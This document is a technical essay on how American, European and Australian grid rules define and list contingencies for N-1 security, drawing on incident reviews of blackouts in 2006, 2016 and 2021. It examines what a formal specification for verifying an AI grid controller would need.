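The standard does not require planners to simulate all 56 events. Planners identify those "expected to produce more severe System impacts", list them and keep a written rationale. They must also consult neighbouring planners about failures across the boundary. Selecting events is sensible because many are obviously harmless, but planners do it before running the simulations that would justify the selection. Expectations can mislead, as in Thacker's four-bus grid, where the worst pair of failures looks like the most harmless. The standard requires only a rationale for the selection, whereas a verifier would need a proof that the omitted events are no worse than the listed ones.

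Planners also sample the situations s. For the next five years, the steady-state studies must cover peak demand in two of the years and lower demand in one. Each study must include variations that test assumptions such as the load forecast. One further study covers peak demand in a later year. The planner does not have to fix a failure that occurs in only one variation. Requiring a proof for every load in area B from 0 to 700 MW would therefore be much stricter than the standard.

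The planning studies are more thorough than control-room software in one respect, because they must include the knock-on effects of each failure, such as generators that trip on low voltage and lines that trip when their relays detect too much load. But some of the pass conditions depend on criteria that planners set themselves, including voltage limits and "acceptable damping" of power swings.

Besides the planning events, Table 1 lists extreme events. They include the loss of an entire substation or power station, every line on a right-of-way, or two generating stations through causes such as a gas pipeline failure, a wildfire, a hurricane or a successful cyberattack. If a study finds that an extreme event would cause cascading, the planner must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but is not required to carry them out. If the system fails to meet the requirements for a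 planning event, the planner must produce a corrective action plan.

The standard doesn't give a reason for this difference, but a pass mark would be hard to define because a wildfire can be any size and no grid survives all of them. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of American utilities, told FERC that the gravest threats are mostly specific to an area, so no standard could describe them all. FERC had asked whether limiting the wildfire and storm entries to two generating stations was too narrow. NERC pointed to a catch-all entry for "other events based upon operating experience", and FERC was satisfied. That entry prompts an experienced engineer to think about local dangers, but a verifier can't check a grid against it because it doesn't list the events.

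The boundary between the two kinds of event can look odd. If all three lines of the two-area grid hung from the same towers, the grid would have to meet the standard's performance limits after losing two adjacent lines, which is a P7 event. Planners would only have to study the loss of all three, even though it would cut off all of area B's imports.

### Extreme heat and cold

Severe weather can make a grid vulnerable before anything has failed. In February 2025, FERC approved a separate standard, TPL-008-1, which requires planners to assess extreme heat and extreme cold at least once every five years. They start from benchmark weather events that NERC derives from 43 years of meteorological records (FERC, 2025). In the formula, the standard mainly extends the range of situations s that planners have to test. A heatwave raises demand across a whole region while reducing what lines and power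 stations can deliver, so a failure that is harmless in mild weather may not be harmless then.

The benchmarks give planners a definite starting point, unlike the phrase "severe weather" in the list of extreme events. But they are limited by the 43-year record, because it may contain few examples of the worst combinations and the climate is changing.

### When the demand disconnects itself

Nearly every entry in the planning categories removes equipment that supplies or carries power. On 10 July 2024, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand instead. NERC's *Incident Review* traces the event to a failed lightning arrestor on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States. The line's controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each fault correctly in 42 to 66 milliseconds, but local voltage fell to between 25% and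 40% of normal during the faults, and data centres switched to their own backup power. PJM places the event in the territory of Dominion, the main utility in Virginia.

Some data centres count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The repeated attempts to restore the line caused three dips, and at the third about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours. Nobody had planned for this interaction, which caused much of the loss. Generation then exceeded demand, so frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks to lower it. None of this endangered the grid, but NERC warned that the risk would grow with the size of the loads.

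Under Table 1, the initiating event was an ordinary P1 failure of one line. No planning event consists of losing a load, and "Loss of a large Load" appears only among the extreme events. The standard forbids planners from counting on customers' equipment to disconnect itself to meet the steady-state limits, but that rule doesn't make such a disconnection a contingency.

Data centres switched to backup power again in February 2025, on a similar scale. On 22 July 2026, a fault on another 230 kV line in the same territory sent about 3,800 MW to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that protection again worked correctly. Dominion's preliminary analysis puts the drop at 22% of the load in its zone. About three-quarters of the lost load disconnected at once, which raised the voltage and caused more data centres to disconnect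 about a minute later. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, well inside the 30-minute limit. The chair of PJM's Operating Committee said that the data centres were too sensitive and had disconnected too early.

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and issued a first alert in September 2025. The replies showed that companies generally lacked adequate methods for handling these loads. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). In it, NERC asks planners to identify credible contingencies in which the combined loss of computing load would break their criteria, and to add them to their contingency files. Doing so would fill the gap in the list, but it is not mandatory. Companies had to report by 3 August what they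 were doing, but they face no penalty if they take no action.

In July 2026 FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file binding standards for computing loads by the end of the year, and a plan for further work by March 2027. NERC put three drafts out for comment in August, and its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) scheduled the board's vote for December. According to Henry's summary, the drafts would require data centres to supply models of when they trip and how they recover, install recording equipment and obey operators' instructions. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. They do not yet set the voltage dips that a data centre must ride through without disconnecting, a requirement Wharton expects in 2027.

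Until then, the size of the contingency depends on settings inside privately owned data centres. A planner simulating the loss of one 230 kV line in northern Virginia needs to know how many voltage dips each data centre tolerates, how quickly the line will try to reconnect, and what voltage would cause the next group of customers to disconnect. A world model that treats demand as fixed would leave out the 3,800 MW.

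## List the failures: the three European classes

European law sorts failures into three classes, mainly by whether the lost equipment shares a cause, and each transmission system operator (TSO) then compiles its own list. The classes come from *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs how TSOs in the European Union run their grids. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dates the current consolidated version to 15 March 2021. ACER's *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019) sets out the procedure for building the list. Both documents concern operation, from a year ahead to real time, whereas NERC's Table 1, which has no equivalent in European law, is for planners.

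### What the "1" counts

Under the regulation, a grid meets the N-1 criterion if the elements still operating in a TSO's control area after a contingency can stay within operational security limits. The "1" refers to one contingency from the TSO's list, and a single contingency may involve several components. If the list includes the collapse of a tower that carries two lines, the grid must withstand the loss of both lines to meet N-1.

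An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch, such as a line or transformer, or a single injection, such as a generator. An exceptional contingency is several simultaneous losses with a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is either several simultaneous losses without a common cause or any loss of generation larger than the "reference incident", the biggest sudden imbalance for which TSOs size their fastest reserves.

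The regulation also applies the criterion afresh after a loss. Once a disturbance has removed a line, the TSO must restore the normal state as soon as possible, and the grid without that line becomes the new starting point. The starting point also includes planned outages, so if one of the three lines in the two-area grid is out for maintenance, the TSO has to test the loss of each of the other two.

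### How a TSO builds its list

Article 33 of the regulation requires every TSO to keep a contingency list that covers its own area and any outside failures that could endanger it. Ordinary contingencies go on the list, but ACER's methodology allows a TSO to leave out those that could never have unacceptable consequences.

An exceptional contingency goes on the list if an "occurrence increasing factor" makes it more likely than usual. Permanent factors are the location and design of the equipment. Temporary factors are operating conditions, weather or other environmental conditions, and ageing or a defect common to a type of equipment. ENTSO-E's *Supporting document to the all TSOs' proposal* (2018), which explains a draft of the methodology, gives examples. Unstable ground in the mountains can bring down towers, and salt in sea air can damage coastal substations. Maintenance can make a busbar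 fault more likely, and digging can damage two cables in the same trench.

Exceptional contingencies can also qualify by their consequences, however unlikely they are. The TSO compares the consequences in its area with what national law treats as acceptable or, if there is no such law, with its own internal rules. It must also consider whether the cost of guarding against the failure is proportionate to the risk. This cost test comes from the methodology. The regulation requires TSOs to include high-impact exceptional contingencies and doesn't mention cost.

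For a given situation s, the list is therefore roughly

C(s) = O ∪ {e ∈ E : P(e) or T(e, s) or [H(e, s) and K(e, s)]}

Here O is the set of ordinary contingencies and E is the set of exceptional ones. P means that a permanent factor applies, T that a temporary factor applies now, H that the consequences would be unacceptable, and K that the cost of protection is proportionate. The formula omits a few adjustments, such as adding failures that neighbouring TSOs agree to include.

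European law specifies how these conditions combine but leaves most of their content open. Each TSO decides which factors are relevant and when they apply, taking past incidents into account where it has records. ENTSO-E explains that this depends on how each grid was designed, which is reasonable because a storm that threatens one line may be harmless to a sturdier one. The methodology doesn't give the wind speed that a verifier would need. The supporting document defines a factor as significant if it raises the probability enough to change how the TSO manages the contingency, which is circular.

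The classes also depend on probability. ENTSO-E describes ordinary contingencies as likely enough to always cover, and out-of-range ones as too unlikely to cover at all. Neither the regulation nor the methodology defines "likely" numerically, although the methodology has an article on moving towards probabilistic risk assessment.

### Five failures in the two-area grid

The table applies the procedure to the 230 kV substation in area B, where lines 1 and 2 share towers and a bus section, and line 3 is separate.

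| Failure | Class | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Line 3 trips | Ordinary | Yes, unless it could never have unacceptable consequences |
| A tower carrying lines 1 and 2 falls | Exceptional (same tower) | If a factor applies, such as unstable ground or a severe storm, or if the consequences qualify |
| A fault on bus section 1 disconnects lines 1 and 2 and a transformer | Exceptional (one fault, several losses) | If a factor applies, such as maintenance on the busbar, or if the consequences qualify |
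| Several data centres disconnect after one voltage dip | Exceptional (common cause) | If a factor applies or the consequences qualify |
| Lines 1 and 3 fail independently at the same moment | Out-of-range | No |

The TSO first checks the permanent factors for the tower. If the ground is unstable, the tower is on the list all year. If the ground is solid, the TSO checks the temporary factors and may list the tower during a severe storm, until the weather clears. In calm weather, the TSO can list it only because of the consequences of a fall. If area B is importing 400 MW, it could lose its whole supply from A. The TSO then has to decide whether that would be unacceptable and whether prevention is worth the cost.

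If the operator can't act after a failure, guarding against the tower's fall means cutting imports from 400 to 200 MW, at an extra $8,000 an hour. The main attraction of temporary factors is that protection for a six-hour storm would cost $48,000, while year-round protection would cost about $70 million. But they also make an AI controller's specification change with the weather, so the proof has to cover the moment when the tower's fall is added to the list and imports are still at 400 MW.

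ACER's examples of exceptional contingencies include generating units that disconnect together because of a voltage drop, but not customers that do. The TSO has to apply the regulation's definitions to anything the examples omit. Under those definitions, losing several demand facilities at once to the same voltage dip is exceptional because the losses have a common cause. The data-centre losses seen in Virginia would therefore be exceptional under the European scheme, though a TSO would still have to recognise that such losses can happen.

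If lines 1 and 3 failed independently, line 2 would carry the same load that line 3 would carry after the tower fell. The two cases are treated differently only on the claim that independent failures almost never coincide, so it matters whether two failures really are independent. A defect shared by the relays on both lines would make their joint failure exceptional, but a TSO that doesn't know about the defect would class that failure as out-of-range and never simulate it.

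### When a TSO may decline to comply

Article 35 requires the TSO to simulate every contingency on its list and assess the risks. The TSO must take action to restore compliance with N-1 as soon as possible if it might not be able to act in time after a failure, or if the disturbance could spread to other grids.

A TSO need not comply during switching sequences or during the time it needs to prepare and activate remedial actions. The article gives no maximum for either period, so a formal specification would have to add one. A TSO also need not comply while the consequences would stay within its own control area, unless its member state decides otherwise.

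ACER's methodology narrows this last exemption by limiting when a TSO may accept a cascade, which it calls an "evolving contingency". A cascade is "verifiable" if the TSO can simulate every step until the grid reaches a stable state. A TSO may accept a verifiable cascade if the damage stays within its own area and is acceptable under national law or internal rules, and if the resulting imbalance is no larger than the reference incident. TSOs may also agree to accept cascades that cross their shared borders, in which case a regional coordinator checks the effects on everyone else.

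The supporting document suggests a procedure in which the TSO simulates the first failure and applies any remedial actions. If these are insufficient or inefficient, the TSO simulates disconnecting everything over its limits, and repeats the process until nothing more trips. If the simulation breaks down or never settles, the TSO may not accept the cascade.

ENTSO-E justifies the exemption on economic grounds, because a small chance of a power cut may be preferable to the certain cost of preventing it. But the exemption can be very wide. Suppose one TSO runs both areas as part of a much larger grid, and area B imports 600 MW. If one line fails and nobody can act in time, the other two also trip, area B blacks out, and the rest of the grid absorbs a 600 MW surplus. If that surplus is smaller than the reference incident, the TSO has simulated every step of the cascade to a stable state.

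Whether it may accept this outcome depends on national law or its own rules, because the methodology doesn't limit how many customers can lose power. Most countries would presumably refuse to black out a whole area because of one line. But a controller could run the grid this way and still satisfy the European text, so a specification also has to include the national limit.

### 4 November 2006: an assumption in place of a calculation

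The idea of an acceptable local loss is older than the regulation. In 2006 the TSOs of continental Europe followed the operating handbook of their association, UCTE. The handbook's N-1 rule let a TSO accept a loss of consumption in its own area if the loss was predictable, locally limited and compatible with secure operation. In November of that year, an unpredicted cascade spread across the continental grid and split it into three parts.

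According to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, a shipyard asked the German TSO E.ON Netz to switch off a double-circuit 380 kV line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. E.ON Netz and two neighbouring TSOs, RWE and TenneT, studied the outage for 01:00 on 5 November and found no violation. The shipyard then asked to bring the outage forward by three hours. E.ON Netz repeated its study but didn't tell its neighbours about the change until 19:00 on 4 November, too late to reduce cross-border trade as planned. The forecast it had sent to other TSOs also omitted the outage.

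Just before the switching, RWE calculated that its own grid would remain secure. E.ON Netz staff checked the existing flows but wrongly assumed, "without numerical computation", that their grid would still meet N-1 once the line was off. After they opened both circuits at 21:38 and 21:39, the flow on another line, between Landesbergen in E.ON Netz's area and Wehrendorf in RWE's, rose by more than 600 MW.

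The two ends of that line had different protection settings. Both companies gave its thermal capacity as 2,000 amperes, but E.ON Netz's relay would trip at 3,000 and RWE's at 2,100. E.ON Netz allowed up to 2,550 amperes for an hour, but RWE's relay would have disconnected the line before the current got that high. E.ON Netz later reported that its dispatchers hadn't known about RWE's setting. RWE responded that it had supplied the figure in 2003, and it mentioned the settings again by telephone that evening. In a formal specification, this would be an error in the limits L, and a valid proof based on E.ON Netz's figure would not have shown that the line would stay connected.

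At 22:10, with the line close to tripping, E.ON Netz connected two busbars at Landesbergen, expecting to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. Again nobody had calculated the effect, and later simulations showed that the current instead rose by 67 amperes. The line tripped two seconds later, and the grid had split into three parts by 22:10:28. The western part was short of about 9,000 MW and then lost more generation as frequency fell. Customers drawing about 17,000 MW lost power, most of them through automatic load shedding, and the disturbance affected more than 15 million households. The TSOs reconnected the three parts within 38 minutes.

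The cascade started with the loss of one line, which would be an ordinary contingency today. E.ON Netz didn't run the check, so a better list would not have helped. UCTE recommended mandatory, regular online N-1 simulations that include failures outside a TSO's own area. The 2017 regulation requires each TSO to analyse contingencies using real-time data and to include influential failures outside its area in its list.

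### 8 January 2021: a component missing from the model

The next split began at Ernestinovo, a substation in Croatia with two 400 kV busbars joined by a switch called a busbar coupler. On 8 January 2021, unusually large flows were crossing the Balkans towards the north-west, many of them through the coupler. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the coupler could carry 1,920 amperes indefinitely, and a relay would open it if the current stayed above 2,080 amperes for five seconds. Between noon and 13:00, the Croatian TSO, HOPS, received more than 50 alarms for currents around 1,536 amperes. Its dispatchers checked the forecast, which predicted no significant change, and continued monitoring.

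They also ran an N-1 calculation and found no violation. As the worst case, they chose the loss of the Serbian line from Novi Sad to Subotica, because it would add the most current to the coupler. But they did not test the loss of the coupler itself. HOPS had modelled the two busbars as a single point, so its automatic calculations didn't include the coupler, and dispatchers would have had to alter the model by hand to test its loss.

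After 14:00 the current rose faster than forecast. HOPS staff discussed moving a line to the other busbar to relieve the coupler, but the coupler opened at 14:04, before they could act. Its flow shifted to two transformers, which tripped about two seconds later, and then to neighbouring lines. The Novi Sad–Subotica line overloaded and tripped. HOPS had checked how losing this line would affect the coupler, but the danger was that losing the coupler would overload the line. The two sides of the grid lost synchronism, and within 20 seconds the lines between them, from Romania to the Adriatic, had disconnected.

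The north-west was left short of 5,800 MW. Automatic schemes disconnected about 1,700 MW of industrial load in France and Italy from customers whose contracts allowed this, and few others lost power. The TSOs reconnected the grid an hour later.

An N-1 proof using HOPS's model would have missed the danger, because no contingency list can include the loss of a component that the model lacks. The coupler opened because too much current was flowing through it, so the way the grid was running helped cause the contingency, unlike with a random event such as a lightning strike. An AI controller that loads equipment more heavily could make such failures more likely, and its world model would need to include the relay settings as well as the contingency list.

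ACER's examples of ordinary contingencies do not include a coupler, though it is arguably a single branch. The expert panel that investigated the split recommended that a coupler be mandatory in the contingency list where an overload relay protects it and its loss would affect other countries. ENTSO-E's executive summary gives the reason, in wording close to the methodology's, that such a relay significantly increases the probability of a trip. The panel also recommended that TSOs model couplers with relevant flow limits and that neighbours exchange relay settings, which E.ON Netz's dispatchers had lacked in 2006.

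ACER (2021) counts 22 recommendations, including one for a separate legal analysis of whether the TSOs had complied with the regulation. The panel, which included ACER and eight national regulators, had not been able to settle that question in the time available.

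## Update the list for storms and bushfires: Australia's practice

In Australia the contingency list changes with the weather, sometimes several times a day. The Australian operator, AEMO, publishes a points table for bushfires and exact distances and times for lightning. Europe's temporary occurrence factors allow something similar but come without figures. AEMO's *Power System Security Guidelines* (2024) contain the rules as of June 2024. AEMO's *Power system operating procedures* lists a newer version dated 20 July 2026, so anyone encoding the rules should check each number against that version.

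### Credible and non-credible contingencies

Under the National Electricity Rules, which cover eastern and southern Australia, a contingency is credible if AEMO considers it reasonably possible in the circumstances, and non-credible otherwise. AEMO generally counts the unplanned trip of any single item of plant as credible. To be secure, the grid must be able to return to within its limits after any credible contingency.

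AEMO normally treats some events as non-credible, including the loss of a busbar, the loss of several lines at once and the tripping of a line at one end only. AEMO's *Review of Power System Reclassifications* (2023) adds three-phase faults. NERC's planning table contains all of these, so N-1 covers noticeably fewer events in an Australian control room than it does for an American planner. Classification also depends on the network's layout. Losing two generators together is normally non-credible, but it is credible if both connect through the same line.

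Non-credible events are not always very rare. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) counts three incidents between October 2025 and February 2026 in which the grid lost two large generating units.

If abnormal conditions make a non-credible contingency reasonably possible, AEMO must reclassify it as credible until the conditions pass. The list is therefore

C(s) = C₀ ∪ {e : R(e, s)}

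where C₀ contains the contingencies that are always credible, and R(e, s) means that AEMO judges event e reasonably possible in situation s. The guidelines contain criteria for R under twelve headings, from floods to cyberattacks. Those for bushfires and lightning are the closest to something a program could run.

### Scoring a bushfire

Intense fire, smoke and hot gases near a power line can trigger its protection, and a single fire can disconnect several lines. When a fire threatens an easement, the strip of land that a line crosses, the line's owner fills in a risk assessment, normally with AEMO. Suppose a fire is approaching lines 1 and 2 of the two-area grid, which share towers. The fire service has confirmed the threat and expects the fire to arrive within the hour. The lines cross native bushland, the fire weather is extreme, and the owner promises to switch a tripped line back on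 by hand within five minutes.

| Factor | Available scores | Sample fire |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Fire service website only: 0; fire service confirms a threat: 3 | 3 |
| Fire position | In the easement within an hour: 5; within 5 km, but speed and direction unclear: 0; no threat: −10 | 5 |
| Circuit type | Adjacent single circuits: 1; two circuits on the same towers: 2 | 2 |
| Fire weather | Extreme: 3; catastrophic: 6 | 3 |
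| Vegetation | Grass: 0; native bushland: 2; plantation: 4 | 2 |
| Reclosing | Owner will reclose by hand within five minutes: −2; will not: 0; automatic reclosing disabled: 3 | −2 |
| Total | | 13 |

Under the guidelines, AEMO should consider reclassification when the score is 13 or more, so this fire just qualifies. It would score 11 in grassland, or 12 if the two circuits were on separate towers.

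The table can score a fire too low when information is missing. If the same fire is 4 km away but its speed and direction are unknown, the position score falls from 5 to 0 and the total to 8, well below the threshold. Yet a note to the table gives speeds of up to 12 km/h for severe forest fires, and at that speed the fire would reach the lines in 20 minutes. A conservative specification would score an unknown direction as if the fire were approaching.

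After the six factors, the form has two blank sections. In one, the line's owner can add other risks it considers relevant and suggest a weight for each. In the other, AEMO can do the same, such as by adding points if the fire has already tripped a line. The table sets no cap on these weights. If the sample fire were in grassland, two extra points for heavy smoke would bring its total back to 13.

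A verifier can add up the points, but it can't determine whether heavy smoke deserves two points or five. A score of 13 only prompts AEMO to consider reclassifying, and AEMO may also depart from its criteria. The practical solution is to make AEMO's decision an input to the specification. The proof would then show that the controller responds correctly whenever AEMO reclassifies an event, but not whether AEMO decided well.

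During a bushfire, AEMO reclassifies the loss of lines regardless of their score if aircraft are spraying fire retardant on or over them. Once a fire has entered an easement and nobody can reclose the lines there, their owner must assess all of them together instead of in pairs. If all three lines of the two-area grid crossed the same burning easement, AEMO could reclassify the loss of all three, which would require cutting imports to zero.

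### The lightning rule as an algorithm

For lightning, AEMO relies on each line's record. It considers only double-circuit lines, which carry two circuits on the same towers, and counts a "lightning trip" when a storm disconnects both circuits at once. The rule runs as follows:

1. Classify the line. It is "possible" if it has had no lightning trip in the past three years, "probable" after one, and "proven" after two within three years or if its owner reports that it has deteriorated. A probable line returns to possible after three years without a trip, and a proven line after five.
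2. If the line is possible, take no action during storms.
3. If it is probable or proven, monitor two zones. The attachment zone extends 20 km on either side of the line, and the warning zone covers the next 20 km beyond it on each side.
4. Reclassify the loss of both circuits if lightning strikes the ground in the attachment zone, or if it strikes only in the warning zone but the storm is moving towards the line.
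5. Cancel the reclassification once 30 minutes have passed since the last strike in either zone.

A line that has its first lightning trip on 1 March 2024 is classed as probable until 1 March 2027. If it trips again on 10 January 2026, it is classed as proven until 10 January 2031, and any further trip restarts the five-year period. An owner can return a line to the possible category early by showing that upgrades have made another trip unlikely.

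A programmer could easily implement most of this rule using the live lightning data that AEMO already receives. The rule also requires AEMO to assume the worst case when information is missing, which the bushfire table does not. A few terms still need definitions. AEMO ignores trips caused by "exceptional" events, far beyond what one could expect in a storm, and the rule doesn't specify how to measure whether a storm is moving towards a line. If several double-circuit lines share an easement, AEMO guards against the loss of only one at a time, the one it reasonably considers most critical.

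The situation s also has to include the recent past and several years of trip records, because the present weather alone doesn't determine whether a line is reclassified. Suppose a storm is 30 km from a probable line and moving away. If AEMO reclassified the line when the storm was overhead, the reclassification continues, because lightning is still striking in the warning zone. If the storm has never come closer, AEMO doesn't reclassify the line.

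Because the list relies on past trips, a line gets no protection until lightning has tripped it once. A line can also lose protection too early. The guidelines' version history records that the window for the two 275 kV Ross–Chalumbin lines in Queensland ended on 21 January 2020. Lightning tripped both lines again four days later. Another Queensland pair, Chalumbin–Turkinje, came off the list in April 2021 after five years without a trip. It must have returned to the list, because AEMO reclassified the pair 79 times in the summer of 2022–23.

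The argument for the rule is that it costs much less than year-round protection. If lines 1 and 2 of the two-area grid are classed as probable, a lightning strike within 20 km adds their joint loss to the list, and the operator cuts imports from 400 to 200 MW, at the usual $8,000 an hour. A three-hour reclassification costs $24,000, including $4,000 for the final half hour of waiting. Eighty of these in a year would cost about $1.9 million, compared with $70 million for year-round protection.

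The warning zone is useful because the operator needs time to start the local plant. A storm approaching at 40 km/h takes half an hour to cross the zone, but the operator gets no such warning if a storm forms directly above the line.

### How often AEMO reclassifies

AEMO has to publish a review of its decisions every six months, and AEMO's *Power system reclassification events* lists reports for periods up to April 2026. AEMO's *Review of Power System Reclassification Events* (2022), which covers a winter, and the 2023 review, which covers a summer, give these counts:

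| | May–October 2021 | November 2022–April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 338 | 581 |
| Severe wind or weather | 24 | 13 |
| Bushfire | 0 | 6 |
| Other | 11 | 11 |
| Total reclassifications | 373 | 611 |
| Reclassified events that then happened | 0 | 0 |
| Non-credible contingencies that happened | 29 | 16 |

Lightning accounts for more than nine in ten reclassifications. The winter totals had been rising for years. They were 166 in 2016 and 209 in 2017, according to AEMO's *Reclassification report May to Oct 2017*. Of the 611 reclassifications in the later period, only 73 led to limits that changed which generators ran. In the other cases, the grid was already operating in a way that could survive the loss.

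None of the 984 reclassified events happened while AEMO was guarding against it, but 45 contingencies that it was not guarding against did happen. Part of the reason is that many of those 45 came from relay malfunctions and busbar trips, which no weather rule could predict. The result also gives a rough upper limit on how likely a "reasonably possible" event is in practice. If the reclassified events were independent and equally likely, seeing none in 984 would put the chance of each below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At $24,000 per reclassification, the operator of the two-area grid would then pay at least $8 million, on average, for each double trip it was ready for. That could still be worth paying to avoid a blackout, but neither the bushfire table nor the lightning rule includes a comparison of the two costs.

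AEMO has judged nearly all of its own reclassifications appropriate. It found no fault with the 373 it made in 2021, and its *Reclassification report May 2018 to Oct 2018* found fault with only one of 280. In its 2023 review, AEMO again approved every reclassification it had made, but it also identified two occasions when forecasts of severe wind had probably met the criteria and it declared abnormal conditions without reclassifying anything. Both occurred in the first week of new criteria, and nothing failed.

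On 12 November 2022, AEMO was guarding against the loss of several groups of lines in South Australia, which it had reclassified because of severe wind. At 16:39, with those reclassifications in force, two other lines between South East and Tailem Bend tripped together, according to AEMO's *Trip of South East* (2023). The trip affected both South Australia and Victoria.

AEMO sometimes has too little time to decide. At 13:40 on 25 May 2021, the owner of the Callide C power station in Queensland told AEMO about a possible fire at one of its generating units. AEMO was still considering whether to reclassify when a second unit tripped four minutes later. The station had lost its main and backup direct-current supplies, which disabled both sets of protection on the burning unit. At 14:06 a fault there lasted abnormally long, and lines and other power stations disconnected. Queensland lost about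 2,300 MW of supply and a similar amount of load, most of it shed automatically. A program could have decided within four minutes, but only if someone had already specified how to treat an unconfirmed report of a fire.

AEMO is more cautious after a non-credible contingency has happened. It must reclassify the event as credible unless it obtains enough assurance that a repeat is not reasonably possible. On 3 May 2021, two transformers at Wodonga in Victoria tripped together at 04:39 for no apparent reason. AEMO reclassified their joint loss at 05:32 and cancelled the reclassification that evening, after the owner had isolated the faulty relay inputs. This default suits a formal specification well because it adds protection when AEMO lacks information.

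### The South Australian blackout of 28 September 2016

The most serious failure to update the list came before any of these reviews. On 28 September 2016, tornadoes brought down parts of three high-voltage lines in South Australia, two of which shared towers. The faults caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. A protection setting at several wind farms cut their output after a certain number of dips, and together they lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Imports from Victoria surged to replace it until protection disconnected the main link between the two states. South Australia had far too little generation left, and the whole state lost power, affecting about 850,000 customers.

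AEMO had seen the forecasts of severe wind but had not reclassified any contingency. The rules required only that the grid be able to survive a credible contingency, so it was secure under them until the storm hit.

Reclassifying the loss of one double-circuit line might not have been enough. The tornadoes struck lines far apart, and AEMO didn't know about the wind farms' dip counters, which worked much like the ones that later disconnected data centres in Virginia. To list the actual event, an operator would have had to guess which lines would fall and how many voltage dips each wind farm would tolerate.

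### Guarding against a loss without naming the lines

Australia first addressed the risk in South Australia with a "protected event", a contingency that AEMO must guard against even though it is classed as non-credible. AEMO proposes protected events, and the Reliability Panel, a body within the rule-maker AEMC, decides whether to declare them. According to the AEMC's *Advance notice* on a later request, the Panel must determine whether acting beforehand has a net economic benefit. In 2019 the Panel declared a protected event for destructive winds in South Australia, which AEMO (2023) defines as including gusts of 125 to 164 km/h.

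In 2022 the AEMC made a broader rule on "indistinct events", threats such as a statewide storm that could damage many things, though no one can predict which. AEMO's *Contingency Event Reclassification Criteria Review* describes the resulting changes to the operator's criteria, which took effect on 9 March 2023. The definition of a contingency now covers sudden, unplanned changes in output, consumption or power flow as well as failed equipment. It therefore includes a voltage dip that makes data centres disconnect themselves, and an eclipse. In the first weeks of the new criteria, AEMO reclassified an event across four states because an eclipse was about to reduce their solar generation.

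The revised guidelines separate specific risks, where AEMO can identify the equipment in danger, from widespread risks, where it can't identify the equipment or can't manage the danger through limits on particular equipment. For a specific risk, AEMO normally applies limits prepared for the loss of that equipment. For example, a few lines have lower wind ratings than the regional standard, and AEMO reclassifies their joint loss when imminent severe wind exceeds a trigger level supplied by the owner. For a widespread risk, AEMO takes whatever measures it considers reasonable, such as limiting flows between states, recalling equipment from maintenance or shedding load in advance. A verifier can check the prepared limits but has no standard for checking whether a measure is reasonable.

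The rule for destructive winds in South Australia avoids this problem by specifying the size of the generation loss, so nobody has to list the combinations of fallen towers. When AEMO reclassifies for destructive winds, it must keep the state connected to the rest of the grid after the loss of up to 500 MW of generation, whatever combination of network failures causes it (AEMO, 2023). Frequency must also stay at or above 49 Hz, so that automatic load shedding doesn't start. A verifier can cover the whole range of losses from 0 to 500 MW by proving a bound. The 500 MW limit is slightly above the 456 MW that the wind farms lost in 2016.

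The AEMC Reliability Panel's *Revoking the SA protected event* (2023) ended the protected event on the ground that AEMO could now manage the same winds through reclassification. The AEMC's *Reliability Panel publishes final decision* presents the change as a way to spare customers excessive operating costs. The revocation took effect on 30 March 2024, shortly before a new link between South Australia and New South Wales was due to connect. AEMO had confirmed that it would keep the same operating approach, so the protection changed little at first, but AEMO can now apply it without a declaration by a separate panel that has examined the costs and benefits.

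A limit on lost megawatts also does not protect against other consequences. The AEMC reports that on 16 and 17 October 2024, wind and hail brought down 39 transmission structures in South Australia and New South Wales. The storms caused five incidents and disconnected 183 MW of generation, far less than 500 MW, but they also cut off the city of Broken Hill from the main grid.

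## Set the thermal limits of lines

Each line in the two-area grid can carry 200 MW continuously and 250 MW for 15 minutes. Engineers derive these limits from the highest temperature the wire can tolerate. The wire's temperature depends on the weather as well as the current, so the limits L in the N-1 formula include assumptions about the weather made before verification.

### What heat does to a conductor

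Current heats a conductor, and the heat rises with the square of the current. As the conductor gets hotter, it sags closer to the ground. A safety code sets the minimum clearance, and many American line owners add a few feet as a buffer.

Heat can also weaken the metal permanently. According to PJM's *Bare Overhead Transmission Conductor Ratings* (2022), hardened aluminium begins to soften at 93 °C. The effect is negligible below 100 °C but can be rapid above 200 °C. A common conductor called Drake, which has aluminium wires around a steel core, gets 44% of its strength from the aluminium. If the aluminium loses a fifth of its strength, the conductor loses 9%.

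The line's owner chooses a maximum temperature that keeps sag and weakening acceptable. Weakening accumulates over decades, so the owner has to estimate how many hours the line will run hot. PJM expects most lines to reach their design temperature for at most a few hours a year. An AI controller that loaded lines more heavily could make that estimate too low without exceeding a rating.

### The heat balance

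The usual American method for turning a maximum temperature into a maximum current is IEEE 738, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. When a conductor's temperature is steady, it gains and loses heat at the same rate:

I²R + qₛ = q_c + qᵣ

I is the current and R is the conductor's resistance per metre, so I²R is the heat from the current. The sun adds qₛ, the surrounding air removes q_c by convection, and the conductor radiates qᵣ. All the terms are in watts per metre. Solving for the current at the maximum temperature gives the rating:

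I = √[(q_c + qᵣ − qₛ) / R]

The table applies this to a Drake conductor with a limit of 100 °C in daytime, using data from *Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamic Line Rating for ACSR Conductors using IEEE-738* (Singh, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). At 100 °C, the conductor's resistance is 0.0000939 ohms per metre.

| | 40 °C, still air | 15 °C, crosswind of 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
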